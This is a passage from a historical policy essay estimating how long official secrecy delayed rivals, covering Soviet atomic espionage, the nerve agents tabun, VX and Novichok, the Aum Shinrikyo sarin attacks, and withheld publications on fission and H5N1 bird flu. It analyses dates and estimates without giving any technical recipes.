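Stalin knew about the American project for years without treating his own as urgent. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway puts the whole project at roughly a thousand people or fewer. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to do what good intelligence about the American bomb had not, and two weeks later he made building a Soviet bomb the country's first priority.

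Uranium was then the most pressing shortage. Soviet officials had not prospected for it properly and did not know where they would get enough. They found the large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, only in 1946. Intelligence about how the Americans used uranium could hardly have helped them find these deposits. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

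Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany in 1945 and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the experimental reactor. If Kurchatov was right, the oxide may have saved about as much time as the lowest estimates for all the spying. American troops had removed another thousand tons from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone.

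During the war, Kurchatov asked the United States for eight tons of uranium oxide and eight tons of uranium salts under Lend-Lease, the scheme through which it supplied its allies. Groves did not want to help, but feared that a refusal would reveal the American project. He sent a thousand pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. The shipment helped Kurchatov's experiments but did not keep the project secret, because Stalin already knew about it.

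The Soviet Union's experimental reactor started in December 1946, almost exactly four years after Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago. The first Soviet bomb test also came about four years after the first American one. The United States took between 31 and 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, and the Soviet Union took just over 32. The whole gap had therefore opened by the end of 1946.

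Stolen information may still have helped the Soviet Union after 1946. The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and had a much smaller industrial base than the United States, so without the information it might have taken longer than the Americans had. Even with it, the Soviet Union was no faster than the Americans, who had been doing everything for the first time.

Part of the reason is that Soviet engineers had trouble making plutonium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they had to shut down their first reactor for a year. If he meant the production reactor, he may have been rounding up, because it started only fourteen months before the test. Even a shorter shutdown could have delayed the bomb, no matter how well the designers had done their work.

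### When the bomb design would have been late

Soviet designers had Fuchs's detailed description in June 1945, but the production reactor did not start until three years later. Without Fuchs and Hall, they could have spent considerably longer on the design and still finished by the time the plutonium was ready, provided they started on the right kind of bomb.

That depends on when they would have discovered that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. Suppose they had discovered it at date s and then needed d years to produce a working design, while the rest of the project kept to its actual schedule. The stolen warning and design together would have saved:

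saving = (s + d) − August 1949

If the answer is negative, the saving is zero. The table gives some invented cases.

| Problem discovered | Design takes 2 years | Design takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947, from traces of plutonium made in the experimental reactor | No saving | About 4 months |
| June 1948, when the production reactor starts | About 10 months | About 22 months |

Nobody knows which case is closest to what would have happened. Soviet scientists might have spotted the problem in the first traces of plutonium, or they might have spent years on the simpler bomb. The calculation also leaves out any time that spying saved on the reactors and the extraction plant. Still, it shows how a complete set of bomb plans could save a country less than two years, even if the country would have needed three years to draw them up itself.

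The possibility of a uranium bomb also limits how much time espionage could have saved. The simpler bomb design works with highly enriched uranium, and Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have used this design if the uranium had been ready in time. Soviet plants produced none until 1951. If the plutonium route had failed completely, the Soviet Union might have built a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952. Stolen information about plutonium would then have saved about two or three years at most. This limit is uncertain because spies had also supplied information on enrichment, and Soviet engineers might have needed longer without it. But the government would presumably have spent more on uranium if its plutonium project had been failing.

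### Estimates of the time saved

The best-known estimates rest on very different evidence.

| Estimate by | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, November 1950 | One to two years, for Fuchs alone | American knowledge of what Fuchs had known |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months, for all the spying | Published histories, including Holloway's |
| Holloway, in 1994 | A bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so roughly two to three years | Soviet archives, interviews, and the strength of Soviet physics |
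| Wellerstein | No figure | The Soviet scientists redid the work, which makes a figure hard to give |

Dean made his estimate in a magazine interview, which a newspaper summarised under the headline *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. He had a good idea of what Fuchs knew, but he could see very little of what Soviet scientists had done with it. American officials were also still shocked by Fuchs's confession. The following April, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy assessed the damage in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, the committee judged that Fuchs had done more harm than any other spy "in the history of nations".

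Holloway had much better evidence, since he interviewed Khariton, Sakharov and other leading scientists and worked in Soviet scientific archives as they opened. His dates are less exact than "two to three years" suggests. They run from the start of 1951 to the end of 1952, so the bomb would have come between sixteen and forty months after the real one. The Energy Department's minimum is therefore close to the bottom of Holloway's range. The two estimates are not independent, however, because the department cites Holloway's book as a source for its own.

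One of Holloway's reasons is that Soviet physicists had made good progress towards a chain reaction before the invasion. Sources disagree about how strong Soviet nuclear physics was. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, read the Soviet papers of 1939 and 1940 and concluded that it was as advanced as any other country's. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, which reported this, says that Leningrad had the first working cyclotron (a machine for nuclear experiments) on the European continent. But the reviewer in The New York Review of Books called Soviet nuclear physics "not very strong" and pointed out, following Holloway, that the cyclotron did not run normally until the end of 1940.

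The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in 1951, which is another reason to take that year seriously as an estimate of when it would have had a bomb without espionage. The test shows that Soviet designers didn't have to copy, but not that they would have succeeded by 1951 without spying, because by then they had two years' experience with a working bomb and plutonium from reactors that the earlier project had built. Sakharov's hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what Soviet physicists could do unaided, because his team had not seen the stolen material.

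The physicists' own accounts don't settle the matter. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reports that Mark Kramer, director of Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks spying helped the scientists much more than they admitted, by pointing them in the right direction and helping them avoid false leads. But many of Khariton and Kurchatov's colleagues would have had nothing to admit, because they didn't know they were working from stolen information and believed for decades that they had done everything themselves.

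Gordin gives no estimate of his own. Replying to his reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, he says that he avoids counterfactual reasoning altogether. His caution is understandable, but a government deciding what to keep secret has to guess how events would differ without secrecy, even if it never writes the guess down.

A saving of one to two years fits the critical path best. Three years is possible, but only if Soviet scientists would have discovered the plutonium problem late and then solved it slowly, or would have lost a lot of time on the reactors as well. A saving of zero is harder to believe, because Kurchatov thought at the time that the stolen material was sparing his project a great deal of work, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its value.

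### What the Americans expected

Between 1945 and 1949, American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb ranged from two years to forty, or never. In the autumn of 1945 Groves first estimated ten years, then five to twenty, and then fifteen to twenty, with twenty more likely. He was an engineer who had run an enormous industrial project, and he thought pure science mattered little compared with engineering. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, had met Soviet physicists in the 1930s and thought more highly of them than Groves did.

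By 1949 most forecasts for a Soviet bomb had settled between five and ten years. Gordin says the forecasters had no better information than before, but time had passed and officials needed a number they could plan with. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written before the first Soviet test, forecast a bomb in mid-1953 but allowed for one as early as 1950. In September 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, the agency was still forecasting 1951 at the earliest.

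Kurchatov first planned to finish the bomb in 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet its deadlines, and the project later postponed them again. The Soviet Union finished the bomb in 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had first planned but years earlier than most American forecasters had expected.

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were too late partly because they underestimated Soviet uranium, so espionage does not explain all of the gap between the forecasts and the actual date. Groves believed that the West could control most of the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States already controlled about 90 per cent of the uranium and thorium supply. Soviet prospectors found enough once they began looking seriously, and the CIA later admitted that its earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. Even a forecaster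 who knew about every spy at Los Alamos would probably have predicted too late a date if he believed Groves about the ore.

### What secrecy still cost the Soviet Union

Almost all the estimates are of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Without spying, secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by that amount plus the delay it caused despite the spying. To estimate this second part, one has to assume a date when the Americans would otherwise have published. If they had released everything in August 1945, including bomb designs, plant drawings and operating records, Stalin would not have started his crash programme any sooner, because he started it that month anyway.

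Full publication would have relieved Beria of the fear that the documents were a trap. It would also have let Kurchatov speak openly to his colleagues and train engineers from real plans. But as Wellerstein points out, most of the effort of making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. Soviet engineers had some help from spies with that part, but had to work out most of it themselves. Detailed American records might have spared them some of the trouble with the reactor, but could not have supplied the missing uranium or the experience of running a reactor.

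Checking the bomb design probably added little to the remaining delay, because Khariton's team could do it while other people mined uranium and built reactors. Time lost at the plutonium plants mattered more, because the bomb could not be finished without their plutonium. A few months to a year is a reasonable guess for the delay that secrecy still caused after August 1945, but it is only a guess. The true figure depends mainly on how much of the trouble at the plants American records could have prevented.

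Secrecy during the war may also have delayed the Soviet bomb. If Stalin had known for certain in 1944 how close the Americans were to a bomb, he might have sent prospectors to look for uranium earlier. But he could not have started mining in Germany before his army got there, and until 1945 the Soviet Union had little to spare for a weapon it could not use in the war it was fighting.

Spying saved the Soviet program an estimated one to two years, while secrecy still delayed it by an estimated few months to a year. If every spy had failed, American secrecy might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb after Hiroshima by roughly the sum of the two, between a little over one year and three years. Secrecy probably accounted for no more than a year of the actual four-year gap between the American and Soviet tests. The war, Stalin's late decision and the search for uranium explain most of the rest.

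## Nerve agents: secrets from tabun to Novichok

Nerve agents are poisons that block an enzyme the body needs to control its muscles and breathing, and a tiny amount can kill. Governments kept some of them secret for a few years and others for decades. It is much harder to say how long the secrecy delayed anyone, and in some cases it may have caused no delay at all. One might expect it to delay a rival for longer than it delayed the Soviet bomb, because making a nerve agent doesn't require a uranium mine or a reactor, so knowledge is a larger part of what a rival lacks.

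### Tabun

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for a new insecticide when he made tabun. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Gerhard Schrader* dates this to 23 December 1936. According to Kirby, a historian of chemical weapons, tabun's military use became clear when a single drop on a laboratory bench gave off a dangerous amount of vapour. The company told the German army, which kept the discovery secret. Schrader found sarin in 1938. A third agent, soman, followed in 1944, too late for Germany to put it into production, according to OUPblog.

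IG Farben's tabun factory began production in 1942. By 1944 Germany had enough tabun to kill everyone in London, according to *A History Of Chemical Warfare* on AirVectors, an independent history site, though such estimates assume that all of it reaches people. The Allies recognised what Germany had only in April 1945, after the secret had lasted eight years and four months, when their troops captured shells with an unfamiliar filling and their chemists tested it. They had not rediscovered tabun or got the secret from a spy, and it might have lasted longer if Germany had been winning the war.

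Nerve agents stayed secret partly because German security was tight and partly because hardly anyone was looking for such a weapon. Allied planners expected another war of mustard gas and phosgene, the most successful gases of the First World War, and their plans for retaliation relied on both. Allied chemists had found many new agents, but Kirby describes these as mostly extensions of what they had learned by 1918. Britain's secret weapon was a variant of mustard gas for aircraft to spray from a great height.

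British chemists studied compounds related to tabun during the war. They found some that were very poisonous, but did not search far enough to find tabun or sarin. Tabun was one compound among a great many, and no one had told them that the family contained something so much deadlier than what they had. Knowing that British laboratories were working on these chemicals would therefore not have been enough to predict that they would have tabun within a year or two.

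In 1943 a British intelligence report described a new German gas with unusual effects, apparently based on the interrogation of a captured chemist, but nobody acted on it. One prisoner's story was weak evidence, and British experts had no sample to test. Beria had responded to the MAUD report in much the same way. In both cases the existence secret had leaked, but the leak had little effect because the people who heard it did not believe it or had more urgent things to do.

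The delay was much shorter than the eight years of secrecy. IG Farben needed about five and a half years to get from Schrader's discovery to a working factory. If the company had published the discovery in early 1937 and British chemists had copied it at the same pace, Britain would have had its own tabun by the middle of 1942, nearly three years before its troops captured some. If the British had ignored the paper until war broke out in September 1939, the same pace would have taken them to the spring of 1945, and secrecy would have delayed them by almost nothing. They might also have worked much faster in wartime than IG Farben had. In most plausible cases, the delay would have been between zero and three years, or a little more if Britain had hurried.

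The Allies lost more time on defence. An army can start work on detectors and treatments as soon as it learns that a poison exists, without first building a factory, so publication in 1937 could have given the Allies several more years to prepare. AirVectors describes the troops who landed in Normandy in 1944 as almost defenceless against a gas attack.

### Why Germany expected retaliation in kind

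Germany made the opposite mistake of believing that the Allies already had nerve agents. As historians usually tell it, Hitler asked about this in 1943. Otto Ambros, the IG Farben manager responsible for tabun production, told him that the Allies could probably make tabun too, because the chemistry behind it had been in print for decades. German chemists had also noticed the odd absence of related insecticides from American journals, and suspected censorship. There was some wartime censorship of insecticide research, but it seems to have been meant to protect information about DDT, which killed the insects that spread typhus and malaria among troops.

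A gap in the journals shows at most that someone is hiding something. Georgii Flerov guessed correctly what the Americans were hiding because he knew the missing papers would have been about fission. The Germans wrongly assumed that a gap concealed work on nerve agents, because they were keeping such work secret themselves.

It is less clear how much the mistake contributed to Germany's decision not to use tabun. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* (2017) reports that Hitler resisted calls to use nerve agents, and AirVectors attributes this partly to his having been gassed in the First World War. He also had good reason to fear retaliation with ordinary gases such as mustard, since Allied bombers could reach most German cities by 1944. Anyone who believed Ambros had a further reason for restraint. Germany was the only country with nerve agents, but Allied secrecy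 kept its leaders from knowing this, so they could not take advantage of it.

The Soviet army captured the tabun factory, and the Western Allies captured stocks of tabun and questioned German chemists. Within months of the first shells turning up, several governments knew that nerve agents existed and how Germany had made them.

### The V-agents

In the early 1950s, several teams found a deadlier group of nerve agents, the V-agents, at around the same time. The teams included chemists working on insecticides at the British company ICI and at Bayer in Germany, as well as a Swedish defence laboratory. Many companies were exploring this kind of chemistry for farmers after 1945, so someone was far more likely to come across another weapon than when Schrader found tabun.

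ICI began selling its compound in 1954 as an insecticide called amiton, which is so poisonous that it is now banned commercially. The British government studied the same substance as a possible weapon under the code name VG, according to Arms Control Law's *History of nerve agent assassinations*. The government could classify its military tests and the agents it developed from them, including VX, the best-known of the group, but it could hardly classify a product that farmers could buy, or stop German and Swedish chemists from working on similar compounds.

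The Soviet Union began developing its own V-agent in 1957, after learning of the Western work, and produced a close relative of VX. This was about five years after the first discoveries and three years after amiton went on sale. If Soviet chemists were interested from the start, secrecy about the discovery can account for about two of the five years. During the other three, anyone could find out about amiton, though secrecy about the military tests may still have kept the Soviet Union from seeing why it mattered. Soviet chemists may also have been busy with sarin and soman.

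British scientists could not tell how far the Soviet Union had got, and this made some of them reckless. Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*, which draws on the work of the historian Ulf Schmidt, reports that scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, ran unauthorised experiments because they feared the Soviets might already have a V-agent. In 1958 an assistant director and a colleague probably gave themselves half a lethal dose of VX. Both survived without apparent harm, and the assistant director argued afterwards that he and his staff were at liberty to use their own skin. Officials then banned tests on humans, and for the next 15 months the laboratory used only pigs. The scientists' fear was reasonable, since the Soviet programme had started in 1957.

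### Novichok

The Soviet Union began a secret programme called Foliant in about 1971 to develop another class of nerve agents, the Novichoks ("newcomers"). Most of what outsiders know about its origins comes from people who worked in or near it. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), which sets out the findings of a British public inquiry, identifies three of them. Vil Mirzayanov had worked at the Moscow branch of the institute responsible, where he eventually headed the department that protected it from foreign technical spying. Vladimir Uglev had been an assistant to the chemist who developed the Novichoks. Lev Fyodorov, a former chemistry professor, worried that such chemicals might be contaminating Moscow's air and water.

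Mirzayanov first wrote about the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1991, and he and Fyodorov published a fuller account in September 1992. They revealed that the new agents existed and that work on them had continued while the government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, but they did not reveal what the agents were made of. The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov and prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets, which more or less confirmed that he was telling the truth, then dropped the case in 1994.

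The public learned the design much later, when Mirzayanov printed the chemical structures in his memoir *State Secrets*. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) dates this disclosure to 2009, but its own reference to the book gives 2008, which is correct. The existence of the Novichoks therefore stayed hidden from the public for about 20 years, and their design for about 37.

| Secret | Discovery or start of work | Existence secret lost | Design knowledge lost |
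|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun | December 1936 | April 1945, to the Allies | April 1945, to the Allies |
| V-agents | Early 1950s | By 1957, to the Soviet Union | By the 1970s, to the public |
| Novichok | About 1971 | 1991–92, to the public | 2008, to the public |

Even after 1992, few people outside specialist circles had heard of the Novichoks until they made the news in 2018, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons. But Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew of both the programme and the agents by the 1990s.

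In an interview quoted in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, Koblentz says that Western countries wanted to keep information about the Novichoks "as limited as possible" to stop it spreading. The United States kept the Novichoks classified as top secret for years. Governments also wanted to protect the sources who had told them about the agents. Some people feared that regulating the ingredients would burden the chemical industry and give enemies hints about how to make the weapons.

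### The cost of keeping quiet

Western silence helped Russia conceal the weapons from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. But its most demanding rules on declarations and inspections apply to chemicals in its published lists, called schedules. The original lists left out the Novichoks because Western governments did not ask to include them. Russia joined in 1997 and did not declare any Novichoks. Hughes is sure that Russia had them then and still had them in 2018. He cites a letter in which Britain's national security adviser said intelligence showed that Russia was producing and stockpiling small quantities in the 2000s.

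Whether to list the Novichoks in the 1993 treaty was a difficult choice. A treaty can hardly require countries to declare a chemical without describing it, and describing the Novichoks would have published their design fifteen years before Mirzayanov did. Listing them might also have achieved little, because a government willing to hide a weapon from inspectors could have lied about a listed one too. But without a listing, inspectors had less reason to look for Novichoks, and governments could not easily raise the matter in public.

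The case for official silence was much weaker after 2008, when anyone could buy the structures in a book, but it still had some force because readers could not be sure the book was right. Other published works described different structures, and recent computer studies do not support the very high toxicity that Mirzayanov reported. As long as no government confirmed any of this, someone trying to copy the weapon might have wasted time on the wrong compound. Silence probably would not have delayed a government with good chemists, who could test the possibilities themselves.

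On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer whom Russia had convicted of treason, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Someone had put a Novichok on his front-door handle. Both survived, as did a police officer who had gone to the house. Nearly four months later, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, what looked like a bottle of perfume. It held the same poison, and she died on 8 July. Hughes concluded that Russian military intelligence officers had carried out the attack and left the bottle behind, and that President Putin must have approved the operation. Russia denies it.

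After that, governments had little secrecy left to protect by keeping the agents off the lists. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks that Mirzayanov had described. Russia, which had always denied having such a programme, responded in November with its own proposal, which included another agent that Mirzayanov had described but the three countries had left out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, did not disclose the details of Russia's proposal, but they became public because the US Department of Commerce had to identify the chemicals when it asked the public how the changes would affect American companies.

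The treaty's members approved both proposals in November 2019, after Russia had dropped a group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff judged did not meet the criteria. The OPCW's director-general said it was the first time anyone had updated the treaty's lists, according to Fox News. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov and Fyodorov's disclosure. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new lists still omit one family of Novichoks that Mirzayanov described.

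Hughes declined to print the structures in 2025 because he did not want to help anyone who might try to make a Novichok, "whether amateur or otherwise". The book had been on sale for 17 years and the treaty contained official descriptions, so leaving the structures out could have kept very little from a determined reader. It also did not weaken his findings, which did not depend on the chemistry.

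### Whether the Novichok secret delayed anyone

The Novichok design stayed out of print longer than any other secret covered so far, but it is very hard to find anyone whom the secrecy delayed. The Western powers already had VX and were giving up chemical weapons altogether by the 1990s. They had reason to study Novichoks to detect them and treat their victims, but none to build an arsenal. The formula for delay can't be applied here because there is no actual date from which to subtract a counterfactual one. Some government may have wanted Novichoks in 1995 and been unable to get them, but there is no public evidence of one.

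The years since 2008 are a little more informative. If lacking the design had held other countries or groups back, some might have used a Novichok once they could read about it. Salisbury is the only confirmed attack for which a public inquiry has established responsibility, and the attacker was the state that had invented the weapon. German laboratories and the OPCW also found evidence of a nerve agent of this type in Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician, in 2020. Hughes made no finding on that case, but two United Nations investigators held Russia responsible.

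A government could make a Novichok and never use it, so a lack of attacks does not show that no one else has the weapon. According to Hughes, research in several countries has identified particular Novichoks, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* warns that Russia may not be the only country interested in them. Governments also have easier ways to kill people, and sarin or VX would serve most of the purposes of a nerve agent.

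Skill and equipment are another possible reason. Tests showed that the poison in Rowley's bottle was 97 to 98 per cent pure. Hughes accepted expert evidence that a modern, well-equipped laboratory could perhaps make a Novichok, but that reaching such purity, or working safely, would be very difficult without the sort of facilities a state has. This evidence concerns a weapon of that quality, and a less pure batch could still kill.

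### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, is the best example of a group that had the published knowledge and struggled to use it. It had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists, and received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). The chemistry of sarin had been in print for decades when the cult released it on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

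CTC Sentinel treats the attack as evidence that even terrorists with scientific training and a great deal of money could not build a true weapon of mass destruction. The attack killed thirteen people, a small number for a nerve agent released in crowded trains. By most accounts the sarin was only about a third pure, compared with 97 to 98 per cent for the Novichok in Rowley's bottle, and the cult's way of releasing it was crude. The cult had also failed in its attempt to build a factory that could make sarin by the ton. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used information from senior insiders to examine the cult's many difficulties.

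But the cult made its first sarin fairly quickly. It began work in 1993, and in June 1994 it killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thinks chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his remarks at the launch of an earlier edition of the study. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

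Danzig and CTC Sentinel are describing different stages of the work. Within about a year, a trained chemist with a recipe could make enough sarin to kill several people. Making tons of it, or killing thousands of people with it, required engineering skills that the cult lacked and could not get from a recipe. Without the recipe, the cult would have had to discover a nerve agent itself, which British government chemists had failed to do in the 1940s despite far more experience and the urgency of war. A secret that delayed the Allies by three years at most might therefore have stopped the cult altogether, if it had still been a secret in 1993.

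The Tokyo attack probably makes the practical difficulties look larger than they were. The cult had destroyed most of its sarin in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of it near one of the cult's sites. It then rushed the Tokyo batch because it expected a police raid. With a few undisturbed months, its chemists could probably have made a purer batch.

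## Withholding publication: fission and H5N1 influenza

Governments could order the chemists who made tabun and the Novichoks to keep their work secret. University scientists normally publish what they find, so anyone who wants a finding withheld has to persuade them, and often journal editors too. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried to get findings on nuclear fission withheld in 1939. The American government tried to do the same with two papers on H5N1 bird flu in December 2011. One appeared in full about four and a half months later, and the other after about six months.

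### Szilard's appeal for silence

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, about five years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. He saw its military uses, told few people, and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934 but did not publish it. As far as Ord can tell, nobody else thought of it until news of fission spread in January 1939. That news made the idea easy to reach, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each had it independently within about a week.

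Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. After recovering, he persuaded Fermi, with some difficulty, to hold back. Joliot's team in Paris refused, and published two articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The April article reported how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which was enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

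Joliot's refusal was enough to end the silence, but if he had agreed, the delay would still have been short, perhaps a few months at most. Three physicists had reached the idea within a week, and any good laboratory with uranium and a neutron source could have made the measurement.

Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, since they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he believed that science had to stay completely open and above national disputes.

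### The American agreement

American physicists became more willing to withhold papers after war broke out in Europe. In 1940 one of them, Gregory Breit, organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission before printing them. The scheme was voluntary, and it protected physicists' credit for their work by allowing journals to print withheld papers after the war with their original submission dates. Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner not to publish an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. It appeared in 1946, nearly six years after Turner wrote it.

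According to Ord, the Americans worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be suitable for a bomb, German physicists did the same in July, and the British followed early in 1941. Turner's six-year delay in publishing therefore gained at most two months against Germany.

Soviet physicists first learned of the idea from spies in 1943. They could have learned of it three years earlier from Turner's article if it had been published, but only if they had noticed it. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and scientists on the secret project protested. Soviet physicists seem to have overlooked the paper until the spies' reports gave them a reason to look for it.

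### Graphite and the German reactor

The best-known argument that withholding fission research slowed Germany's work concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Fermi's measurements showed that very pure graphite would work, but Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and got a result that made it look unsuitable, perhaps because his sample contained impurities. The German project therefore relied on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. On this account, Fermi's figures would have exposed Bothe's mistake, and Szilard's persistence kept Germany from building a reactor.

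Bothe's mistake was easy to make, and British scientists made the same one. It was also hard to notice, because a team that has measured a material and rejected it has little reason to measure it again. The British scientists did not learn of their error until the Americans told them.

It is less certain that publication would have corrected the Germans' error. Soviet physicists also measured graphite, got the correct answer, and published it in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, but the Germans do not seem to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize two years earlier, would probably have attracted more attention, but the information Szilard was trying to keep from Germany was already in a major journal. Ord says the Germans never discovered their error. In other accounts, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced it to impurities in 1941, and army officials chose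 heavy water anyway because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much. If so, the Germans did not need Fermi's paper to discover the error.

The silence probably did not stop Germany from building a bomb, even if it prevented a German reactor. If German scientists had started a graphite reactor in December 1942, when Fermi started his, and then worked as fast as the Americans, they would have tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. They would have worked more slowly, because their budget was far smaller than the American one.

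Silence about how to arrange the uranium inside a reactor may have mattered more to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists knew that graphite was a good moderator, but they considered only an even mixture of graphite and uranium. In 1940 they concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. Szilard had realized in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite would work better, but he did not publish that either. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Knowing that this was possible was enough for Soviet physicists to find the better arrangement almost immediately. Not knowing it for three years probably did little to delay their bomb, though, because they were at war for most of that time and had hardly any uranium.

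### Flerov and the missing papers

The American silence also gave away the fact that there was something to hide. Georgii Flerov and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see what foreign physicists had made of the discovery. He found no response to it, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. (Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when the names first began to disappear, but Flerov's letter belongs to 1942.)

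Flerov's letter was one of several warnings, and Stalin already had reports from his spies, so it is hard to say how much sooner the letter made him act. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent the inference Flerov drew from the missing papers. They could perhaps have kept publishing harmless papers under the same scientists' names, but this would have required someone to write them.

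### Two papers on bird flu

In January 2012 members of an American advisory board wrote that biologists had reached the point physicists reached in the 1940s. They were worried about H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people and did not spread easily between them, but had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily from person to person. Each led a team that produced a form able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects.

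Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). He then sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In October the NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had already reviewed two studies of the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, in 2005, and agreed that the journals should publish them.

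This time the board voted unanimously against full publication. On 20 December the government passed on the board's request that the authors and journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, so readers can follow events almost day by day.

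| Date | Event | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | The US government asks the authors and journals to omit details | 0 |
| 20 January 2012 | Flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in their experiments | 31 |
| 17 February 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting ends with a preference for full publication | 59 |
| 30 March 2012 | The NSABB reverses its advice | 101 |
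| 20 April 2012 | The US government accepts the new advice | 122 |
| 27 April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence | 129 |
| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper | 134 |
| 22 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper | 185 |
| 23 January 2013 | The researchers end their pause | 400 |

Kawaoka's paper therefore came out about four and a half months after the request, and Fouchier's about six months after it. These figures equal the delay only if the journals would otherwise have printed the papers around 20 December, and they might have been slower. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the shortened versions were due to appear in March 2012. If the full versions would also have appeared in mid-March, the delay was about seven weeks for Kawaoka's paper and fourteen for Fouchier's. The delay could also have been longer than six months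 if the journals had been ready to print in October, when the board's review began. Most plausible estimates of the delay fall between two and six months.

### Who had to agree

The advisory board could not forbid publication, and the government's request was not binding. It would take effect only if the authors and both journals' editors accepted it. The journals, one American and one British, agreed to wait while the argument went on.

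American policy made it hard to release only part of the work. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was either open or classified. Classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the teams had done it in open laboratories. The board hoped instead that journals would publish the conclusions and that public health officials and approved researchers would receive the details privately.

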